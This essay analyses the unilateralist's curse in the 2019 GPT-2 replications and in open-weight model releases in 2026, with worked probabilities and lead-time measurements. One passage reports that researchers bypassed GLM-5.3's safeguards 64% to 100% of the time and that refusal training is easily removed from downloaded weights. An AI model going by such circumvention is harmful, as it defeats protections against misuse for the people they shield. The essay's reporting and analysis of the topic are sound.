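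One of the historical cases that Bostrom and colleagues discuss resembles the Brown release. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made one. Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person doing so was enough to cause the damage.

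The argument assumes that all the groups want what is best for everyone and differ only in how they judge the act. Each judges separately and is as likely to overrate the act as to underrate it. Any group can act, and the others can't stop it. The problem is worse if the act is hard to undo, though Bostrom and colleagues say a milder form exists even when the act is easy to undo, because people waste effort reversing mistakes.

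### A worked example with six groups

Let $V$ be the true value of publishing a model, positive if publication does more good than harm. No group knows $V$, but each has an estimate equal to $V$ plus a random error. The errors are drawn from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them are between $-1$ and $1$.

Suppose publication is harmful, with a true value of $V = -1$, and a group publishes if its estimate of $V$ is above 0. A single group will publish by mistake only if its error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time.

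With six groups, all of them have to get it right. The chance of that is 0.841 multiplied by itself six times, or about 35%, so at least one group publishes with a probability of about 65%. With ten groups it is about 82%. The groups in the larger set are no more reckless than the single group was. There are just more chances for a large error. In general, if each of $N$ groups publishes when its estimate is above a threshold $T$, the chance of publication is

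$$P = 1 - \Phi(T - V)^N$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal error is below $x$.

The groups can compensate by raising the threshold. If each of the six acts only if its estimate is above about 0.9, the joint risk falls back to 16%, the same as when one group decides alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a different threshold, which gives the best average result when the true values of such acts are spread around zero. That threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four.

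In this example, a stricter threshold blocks few good releases. Suppose publication is beneficial, with $V = +1$. If the six groups use a threshold of 0, at least one will almost certainly publish. With a threshold of 0.9 the probability is still 99%, because the most optimistic of the six will usually exceed it. If there were really fewer than six groups, the stricter threshold would block good releases more often.

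A group loses far more by being cautious if it believes that five others could publish but is in fact alone. Its chance of publishing a beneficial model drops from 84% to 54%, while its chance of publishing a harmful one drops from 16% to 3%. If every release had a value of either +1 or −1, the strict threshold would be better for six groups unless more than about 98% of releases were beneficial, but better for a lone group only if fewer than about 30% were. How cautious a group should be therefore depends heavily on how many others have the model, and labs in 2019 had trouble finding that out.

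These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the value of publishing GPT-2 on such a scale, or how far the groups' estimates typically were from the true value.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a group that could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough that the groups as a whole no longer act too often. Despite the principle's name, a sufficiently confident group may still act.

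The most obvious way to follow the principle is for the groups to discuss their evidence and reasoning with each other, which may resolve their disagreement. But they may not know who the other groups are, discussion takes time, and sometimes the evidence is what some of them want to keep secret. Well-informed people also go on disagreeing after long discussions.

A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders at an auction offer less than they think the item is worth, because the highest bidder has often overestimated its value. Similarly, a group can reason that its decision matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others must all think worse of publishing than it does.

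*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through this reasoning in a simpler model, where publication is equally likely to be good or bad and each group gets an impression that is right, say, 75% of the time. If one of six groups has a favourable impression and assumes that the other five have unfavourable ones, it should put the probability that publication is good at only about 1.2%, and so stay silent. But if every group reasons like this, all of them will stay silent whatever their impressions, and no group can learn anything from the others' silence. The solution is for a group with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, or about 15% of the time when there are 15 groups.

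According to the post, the curse is much weaker for rational groups. Bostrom and colleagues largely accept this, but they doubt that real people reason so carefully. Under the post's assumptions, at least one of 15 rational groups would still publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each group followed its own impression. A majority vote among the same 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

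The third approach changes who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The groups might follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they can't communicate, each can estimate how such a vote would go. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting, though it would not protect against that person's mistakes.

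The table applies several of these rules to the six groups in the example.

| Rule | Chance of publication if harmful (−1) | Chance of publication if beneficial (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each group follows its own estimate | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Each group demands an estimate above 0.9 | 16% | 99% |
| One group decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| At least four groups must be in favour | 0.7% | 95% |
| All six groups must be in favour | under 0.01% | 35% |

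Voting does well because random errors partly cancel out. If release requires unanimity, the most pessimistic group decides, and it blocks beneficial releases 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example.

### Did the conditions hold in 2019?

The groups' aims only partly overlapped. OpenAI, the Grover team, Leahy and the Brown students all argued in terms of what would be good for the public, although Leahy also enjoyed doing something off limits. AI21 and NVIDIA had commercial reasons to keep their weights private, whatever they thought of the danger. A commercial motive can lead a group to release too much or too little, and the unilateralist's curse doesn't predict which, so it applies best to the groups that were arguing about harm.

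Their judgments were separate but not independent, because everyone had read the same posts from OpenAI. Shared errors weaken the curse. If half the variance in each group's error came from something they all shared, the chance that at least one of the six would publish a harmful model would fall from 65% to about 45%. If the errors were identical, it would be 16%, the same as for one group. But people who read the same announcement still came to very different conclusions. The Gradient published an essay arguing that withholding GPT-2 was unnecessary for safety and bad for future research, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which took the other side.

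Agreement among groups is also less informative when they share the same errors. If OpenAI's posts had exaggerated the danger and other groups had believed them, a vote among those groups would mostly have repeated OpenAI's mistake. A commenter on *The heckler’s veto is also subject to the unilateralist’s curse* points out that listening to peers can correct random errors, but that a bias the whole community shares is a different and harder problem.

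Any group that had trained a good copy could publish it, so this condition clearly held. But people who thought a copy would be dangerous had less reason to build one. Bostrom and colleagues note the same problem with voting. If only those able to act get a vote, the vote may exclude people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to. The groups with copies therefore probably favoured publication more than AI researchers in general did, except for any that had built one mainly to study the risks.

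A group can also reverse a decision to withhold weights but not a decision to publish them, which is a reason for extra caution when it is unsure. But delay can also do lasting harm, because a later release could not restore the time lost by someone who needed the full model for research in the spring of 2019.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had mentioned other groups two days before the Brown students' release, and the students could have learned something from those groups' silence. If five groups had each independently judged publication harmful, that would have been strong evidence against it. But some had probably held back for business reasons or for no particular reason. Suppose again that each group's impression is 75% accurate, and that only two of five silent groups had judged publication harmful. A sixth group with a favourable impression should then put the probability that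 publication is good at 25%, instead of the 1.2% that would be right if all five had independently judged it harmful. If those two had largely taken their view from OpenAI, they would count as little more than one judgment, and the probability would be close to 50%. The students should probably have been less confident than they were, but the silence was not enough to show that they were wrong.

### Leahy's consultation as a remedy

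Leahy publicly asked for counterarguments, which was close to the deliberation that Bostrom and colleagues recommend trying first. The person who opened the forum discussion of his reversal praised it as the way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Leahy didn't consult the other groups that had copies, and he probably couldn't have found them all, but he talked to OpenAI, which knew most about the possible harm.

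Deliberation didn't resolve the disagreement about harm. Leahy kept his own view but withheld the model to protect a norm.

The result of a vote on publication might have depended on who was allowed to take part. Leahy wrote that many of the people who responded to him, perhaps a majority, fully supported publication, but most of the groups that could have published a large model of their own had not done so. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking those able to act, but they also consider including everyone the act would affect, or everyone competent to judge it, and they leave the choice open.

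Leahy's norm of respecting even mistaken safety concerns was also stricter than the principle of conformity. If every group held back whenever any other group objected, each would have a veto, as in the last row of the table. Leahy wanted only a delay, but someone would still have to decide when to end it.

### What if the Brown release did no harm?

The unilateralist's curse is a tendency to do harmful things too often. If publishing OpenGPT-2 was harmless or beneficial, the students' decision was not an example of the curse, even though they were the most optimistic group and acted against the apparent view of others. One confident group's ability to go ahead is useful when the act is good.

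As far as their public explanations show, the replicators didn't respond to others' restraint by requiring a wider margin of confidence before publishing. In the example, that corresponds to a threshold of 0. Under that rule, a large enough error would have led them to publish a harmful model, so the good outcome is only weak evidence that the rule was good.

How much the rule matters depends on how harmful publication would be. If publication has a true value of −0.1, at least one of six groups will publish about 97% of the time, but the average loss is only about 0.1. At −1, the average loss is 0.65. At −3, the harm is so obvious that the chance of any group publishing is below 1%, and the average loss falls to about 0.02. The curse therefore does the most damage when an act is substantially harmful but still easy to misjudge. The value of publishing GPT-2 was probably closer to −0.1 than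 to −1, if it was harmful at all.

This result assumes that errors have the same spread for every model. Groups may disagree much more about a rare catastrophe than about spam, because they have little data on rare catastrophes and must rely on theory. A model with a true value of −3 would then be easier to misjudge than the example suggests.

### Would conformity do more harm than good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, since they may lose friends, funding or their jobs by dissenting, and that much progress has come from people who dissented anyway. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. The post also points out that Bostrom and colleagues admitted in a 2013 draft of their paper that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

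The published paper also considers this objection, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful in the past because it offset people's tendency to obey too much. That tendency may now be weak in modern science, which rewards originality.

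The pressure in machine learning in 2019 was largely to publish, so it is less obvious who the nonconformist was. If the principle of conformity means following existing customs, OpenAI should have published GPT-2 in February. The Brown students broke with OpenAI but followed the usual practice of their field.

OpenAI also made its decision alone. In February it was the only group known to have the full-size model, and by withholding it the company imposed its own estimate of the danger on everyone who might have used it. Others could get around that decision by training a copy, as the students did, whereas nobody could have undone the model's release.

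Treating OpenAI's judgment as binding on every group with a copy would have let one group decide for all. In the example, letting one group decide cuts the chance of a harmful release from 65% to 16%, but it also blocks 16% of beneficial releases. As with the tallest-person rule, nobody else can correct a bias in the deciding group's judgment. The first group to build a model knows it well, which is some reason to listen to that group, but asking several groups and some outsiders would probably work better, as long as no single one of them could block publication indefinitely.

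Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often solve the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Investors and customers similarly filter out bad business ideas, so society benefits from letting overconfident people try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, which he expects when disasters are rare, regulation is weak or the technology is new. He gives future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

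GPT-2 was new and almost unregulated, but few people thought it could cause a disaster, so it fits only part of Armstrong's description. Publishing the weights also did not lead to a further stage of testing that could have stopped the model. OpenAI tried to add such a stage with its staged release, but this covered only OpenAI's own models.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Several groups can now publish models that matter far more than GPT-2 did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge in biology that could help someone cause harm. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower on this test than the company's best closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did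 about as well. At least three developers could therefore each decide whether the public should have such a model.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that developers alone decide whether to release their models, without shared standards, and that thousands of modified versions with the safety training removed are available on Hugging Face. The article describes the conditions that produce the unilateralist's curse, though it doesn't mention the curse itself.

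Some proposals would replace separate judgments with a common test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how openly to release a model based on how safe it has been shown to be and the risks of the setting it is intended for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research into testing models before release for the worst misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm. Better tests would reduce the random errors that cause the curse. Reducing the standard deviation in the example from 1 to 0.5 would lower the chance that at least one of six groups publishes a harmful model from 65% to about 13%. But if every developer used the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake.

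*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the original model's assumption that publication has one fixed value. In Commey's model, skilled attackers and defenders who lack access to a withheld model look for substitutes, such as a stolen copy or a competitor's release. At the paper's baseline rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders find one within a year, so publication at that point gives new access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Publication also helps casual criminals, who would rarely find a substitute themselves, so the comparison doesn't settle whether to publish. Commey finds that each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

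Other groups' models are among the substitutes for any one model, which affects the unilateralist's curse. With more groups, one is more likely to mistakenly decide to publish, but any one release may also add less harm. The first release can still do a great deal of harm, however, if each group assumes that its own will add little.

A vote among developers might not favour withholding either. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) reports that Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and supported only open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing any particular model, and many of them may profit from openness. Still, it suggests that a majority of the companies involved might see withholding as an exception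 that needs justifying.

The article's author expects some harm from open-weight models but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. The author thinks governments will act quickly after the first serious hacking or small biological attack, well before the worst harms become possible. This resembles Armstrong's point about institutions, with the correction coming after the release. The prediction is plausible for hacking, where the damage would probably grow in steps. The author concedes that it is less certain for biological weapons, because attempts are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack to warn governments.

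## How long one lab's withholding lasts

OpenAI could not prevent other groups from building GPT-2, so withholding it could only gain time. A model's lead time runs from its announcement until others have, or can download, something equally capable. GPT-2's lead time was about three to nine months, depending on which event counts as its end. GPT-3's was much longer, and that of one of the best models of 2026 was about two months.

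### Three clocks

Three clocks start when a lab announces a model, and each stops at a different event.

The *matching clock* runs until another group has an equally good model. After that, the first lab can no longer decide alone whether the public gets a model that good. It is hard to tell when the clock stopped, because the other group may not tell anyone about its model. Outsiders usually learn only the latest date it could have stopped.

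The *download clock* is the time until anyone can download the weights of an equally good model. People who could never have trained such a model can then run one, which is far easier. Training a model the size of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars. In his case studies of GPT-3 and similar models for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimates that someone who had downloaded one could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing. He estimates that one very good computer science graduate could set this up in three months.

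The *cost clock* runs until training an equally good model from scratch is cheap. It has no definite end, since a criminal business may easily afford a price that a teenager can't. But it limits how long a model can stay scarce, even if the groups that have one never release it.

### The 2019 intervals

The table lists the events that might have stopped a clock, with the number of days since OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019.

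| Date in 2019 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Grover team announces its 1.5-billion-parameter news model | 76 to 106 |
| 6 June | Leahy announces his copy | 112 |
| 20 August | OpenAI reports more than five replications and publishes the 774M model | 187 |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen publish OpenGPT-2 | 189 |
| 17 September | The Grover team publishes its largest model | 215 |
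| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 | 264 |

Leahy's copy didn't end OpenAI's lead by any of the measures used here. He never published it, so nobody could download it, and it scored worse than the smallest GPT-2, so it didn't match the withheld model. Anyone who trusted his announcement would have recorded a lead of 112 days and had to withdraw the figure a week later.

Another lab probably first matched GPT-2 either before Leahy's announcement or later in the summer, depending on whether Grover counts as a match. Grover was as big as GPT-2 but wrote only news articles, so it could not replace GPT-2 for general use. Another lab had almost certainly matched GPT-2 by 20 August, when OpenAI reported more than five replications. OpenAI's lead over other labs was therefore at most 187 days, and perhaps as little as 76.

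People had to wait 189 days to download a copy of the full-size model, which the Brown students published. The wait was 264 days if only the full quality of the original counts, because OpenGPT-2 seems to have been slightly weaker, and 187 days if the 774M model was close enough. The difference between 187 and 189 is too small to matter, so about six months is a fair answer for most purposes.

### Why GPT-3 stayed ahead for longer

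OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but didn't release the weights. By Cottier's dates, GPT-3 went unmatched for seven months, until DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, had a better model called Gopher in December 2020. DeepMind didn't publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders would have thought that GPT-3's lead was still growing.

By the same dating, it took 23 months for a replication of GPT-3 to become available for download. Meta released OPT-175B, which it had built to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022. It was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests, just within Cottier's limit for a replication. Counting it as a downloadable replication is generous, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved, of whom Cottier thinks there were hundreds to thousands. He also later added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse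 than GPT-3 overall. In November 2022 he was still 90% confident that nobody could download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 without needing approval. By this stricter standard, GPT-3's lead over publicly available models lasted at least two and a half years.

Computing cost was the main obstacle. Cottier puts GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, which is nearly 300 times Andrej Karpathy's estimate for GPT-2. Cottier's estimate for computing rises to $49 million when experiments and failed attempts are included. For a typical model of this kind, total spending on computing was about 16 times the researchers' salaries and 31 times the cost of collecting the raw text. The donation that let two Brown graduates train a full-size GPT-2 would have paid for less than 0.5% of GPT-3's final run.

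Two years after GPT-3, Meta could do the final training run for a similar model for about $1.7 million, or about $6 million including experiments. Most of the saving probably came from newer NVIDIA chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. A group that wanted its own GPT-3 could save most of the cost by waiting. If every group waits, the first lab keeps its lead even without an agreement among them.

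Skill was the next biggest obstacle, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimates that a group with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had, because its budget would have left little room for mistakes. By the same estimate, about $10 million would have been enough for a team of four with two years of combined full-time experience with large language models. Leahy had been in the poorer group's position, on a smaller scale.

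Donated computing can shorten the lead suddenly, because it lets a group that could never have paid for a training run start one almost immediately. Cottier ranks it second among the factors that sped up replication of GPT-3. But a donation large enough to replicate GPT-2 could be far too small for its successor. EleutherAI had sponsored computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, but the model reached only 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion. It was trained with about a sixth as much computation and performed significantly worse than GPT-3. EleutherAI released it in February 2022, 14 months after starting the code. Like Leahy's copy, it was a real attempt at replication, but it doesn't count as a match when measuring how long the lead lasted.

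Published detail helped weaker groups more than stronger ones. Cottier's best guess is that public training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta only two weeks. EleutherAI also copied many of its settings from the GPT-3 paper because it couldn't afford to search for its own. He thinks this copying saved about two weeks. EleutherAI spent perhaps four weeks collecting and cleaning text.

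People copying GPT-2 could check their work against the smaller versions OpenAI had released, but OpenAI published no weights for any version of GPT-3. This probably also helped lengthen the lead, although the difference in cost seems large enough to explain most of it.

### The announcement shortens the lead

Of the factors Cottier lists as speeding up other labs' work, the strongest is publicity about what GPT-3 could do. DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the chips, text and engineers. According to Cottier, they didn't know that such a model would be so useful, or that making language models bigger would improve them so predictably. He guesses that GPT-3's existence sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He can't tell how much of this came from the paper, the hype that followed it, or rumours beforehand.

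Announcing a model while withholding its weights is an odd compromise. Withholding the weights mostly hinders people who can't train their own model. Well-equipped competitors only need to know that the result is worth the money, and they can learn that from the announcement. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that a much larger language model wrote much better text, and gave its size.

A lab can avoid this by not announcing its model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he doesn't estimate by how much. The three clocks don't include this time because they start at the announcement.

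Silence would have defeated OpenAI's other purpose in 2019, however, because researchers can't debate norms for a model they have never heard of, and people who build detectors can't prepare for it. A lab could privately warn a few defenders instead, but that reaches only the people the lab thinks of. How much a lab should announce therefore depends on whether it expects outsiders to do something useful with the warning, and whether its strongest competitors have already guessed the result.

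### The falling cost of training GPT-2

Karpathy's estimates, which Willison quotes, show how much the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell. OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, for a total of about $43,000. Karpathy's run in January 2026 used eight newer NVIDIA chips for just over three hours and cost $73.

The price of an hour on one chip fell from $8 to about $3, which explains only a small part of the difference. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of more than 200, because each new chip does much more work in an hour and researchers have found ways to train a model of a given quality with less computation. Many of Karpathy's recent improvements came from a public project in which people compete to train a small GPT-2 quickly.

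Karpathy works out an average fall of 2.5 times per year, so the approximate cost $t$ years after early 2019 is

$$C(t) = \frac{\$43{,}000}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

On this curve, the cost falls below $10,000 in the autumn of 2020, below $1,000 in the spring of 2023 and below $100 in the autumn of 2025. If $1,000 counts as cheap, GPT-2 took about four years to become cheap to replicate.

The cost fell less smoothly than the curve. Karpathy's figure for 2024 was $672, roughly twice what the formula gives for the middle of that year. The cost fell 64-fold between 2019 and 2024 and then about ninefold more by January 2026. Part of the later drop probably reflects a change in what he was building. The $672 model had GPT-2's design and size, while the $73 model uses newer methods to match GPT-2's test scores and is not a copy of it.

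In 2024, Willison gave an even lower figure, $20, for a "GPT-2 class" model. This seems to be for the smallest version, the 124M model, which Karpathy had just shown how to train in 90 minutes for that price. OpenAI had published that version on the first day, so its cost is irrelevant to what withholding achieved.

The full model, too, was free to download long before training it became cheap, so by 2023 nobody needed to spend $1,000 to train a copy. The falling cost would have mattered if OpenAI, the Brown students and every other group had kept their copies private. In that case, a determined hobbyist could still have trained one within about four years. GPT-3's training cost fell at a similar rate, from $12 million to $1.7 million in two years, or by a factor of about 2.7 per year, but from a much higher starting point. If the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 per year, a $12 million training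 run takes more than ten years to fall below $1,000.

### How far behind downloadable models are in 2026

People now measure the download clock routinely. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between its release and the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Some earlier gaps were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

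These gaps grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December. If developers published such a model every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the gap would average 109 days. People often confuse the gap at release, which measures how long a particular level of ability stayed out of public hands, with the current gap, which measures how old the best downloadable ability is.

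Raschka's measurement differs from the GPT-2 intervals in two ways. It starts when the public can use the closed model, which may be well after the lab built or even announced it, so Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It also covers only levels that an open-weight model has reached. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on 3 December, scored 368 to Kimi's 337, and no open-weight model has yet reached 368.

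Other estimates are mostly somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average on its own general index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) arrives at 4.4 months using the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models doubled this length about every 5.5 months, so if $L$ is the lag and $D$ the doubling time, the closed models can handle tasks

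$$2^{L/D} = 2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. A lead of fixed length is therefore worth more when progress is fast. If the doubling time fell by half and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about three.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train it on them. If so, a lab's real lead may be longer than the popular indexes suggest.

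Two groups have separately measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, where many people worry most about misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model published in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the closed models' lead seems to have shortened.

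In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests. Barry measured the gap of six to seven months about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, so the model was probably only four or five months behind at its release.

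| Measurement | Ability tested | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, at release | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, same model on 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American model on 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
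| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these gaps are no longer than GPT-2's 189 days, and far shorter than GPT-3's 23 months. High training costs protected GPT-3's lead when few groups were trying to match it. They protect a leader less now, because several well-funded companies build such models and routinely publish the weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so it gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company doesn't publish the weights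 of its main models, but this time it also withheld ordinary access through its service.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have matched Mythos Preview within a few weeks. AISI names the two models, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview has 165 points and GPT-5.5 has 162. If matching requires a score at least as high, it took longer, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 171 by October.

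It is harder to say when a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates GLM-5.3 to August, which would make the lead about four months. But GLM-5.3 is five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, the same gap as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By that measure, Mythos Preview still led downloadable models in late October, after more than six months.

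The two answers differ because Anthropic asks whether a model can build a complete attack at all, while the index averages over many tasks. Anthropic's question seems more relevant for judging danger, since an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and gains if people see a free rival as dangerous. Still, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.3 separately and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

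Z.ai had itself delayed releasing the weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. This is some evidence that OpenAI's example, or at least the idea behind it, has spread. The delay was probably short, because Lambert lists the model under August and the American centre had published its assessment by 17 September.

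Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring only work on computers that Z.ai controls, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A developer that delays a release to add safeguards gains little if users can remove them after downloading the weights.

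### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced two further delays that are easy to confuse. One is a form of withholding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause limits who may use a model after Anthropic has built it. It is due to end when a particular task is finished, a condition that OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 never had, though Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough. The pause is only days old, so nobody yet knows how long it will last or how soon others will match the withheld models.

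In the other decision, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

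Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, give a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is much less than the six weeks of lead a lab can lose through such a delay, because much of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continues in Anthropic's smaller-scale research and at its competitors, which are not stopping.

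The estimate does not cover the pause on release. That pause could keep a model from criminals for months without slowing research, especially if Anthropic's own researchers keep using the model. In a small concession on this point, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### What the time is worth

Delaying a model's release protects people only if someone uses the time to prepare. During the six months that GPT-2 stayed out of public hands, researchers surveyed readers, worked on detectors and began developing publication norms. This work was useful, but most readers were about as easy to fool in August as they had been in February.

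Software defenders benefit more directly from a delay, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever gets the model later. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is a better argument for limited release than any OpenAI could offer in 2019. But each flaw must also be repaired, and the repair installed. Suppose a lead lasts 150 days, the maker of a program needs 30 days to write a repair, and its customers take another 60 to install it. Only flaws found in the first 60 days will be closed everywhere before attackers can download an equally good model. Finding flaws later helps less, and a published repair can help attackers find the flaw on machines that don't have the repair yet.

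By October the repair work was under strain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert reads the reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to patch the internet, but he expects the surge in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. A few months' head start may have advanced much of this work while being far too short to finish it.

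How long a lead has to be depends on the task. Fixing the worst flaws in widely used programs may take months. Lifland thinks that learning to make superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the work probably requires an international agreement. Amodei seems to think that much can be achieved without one. They disagree partly about how much safety work AI will soon be able to do. If Lifland is right about how long this will take, no single lab can gain enough time by withholding a model.

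In the 2024 essay on GPT-2 that Willison quotes, Jack Clark admitted to a poor record of forecasting the scale, severity and timing of AI's risks. Poor forecasting is a problem for a lab trying to gain time, because the lab has to judge how long a delay would be worthwhile.

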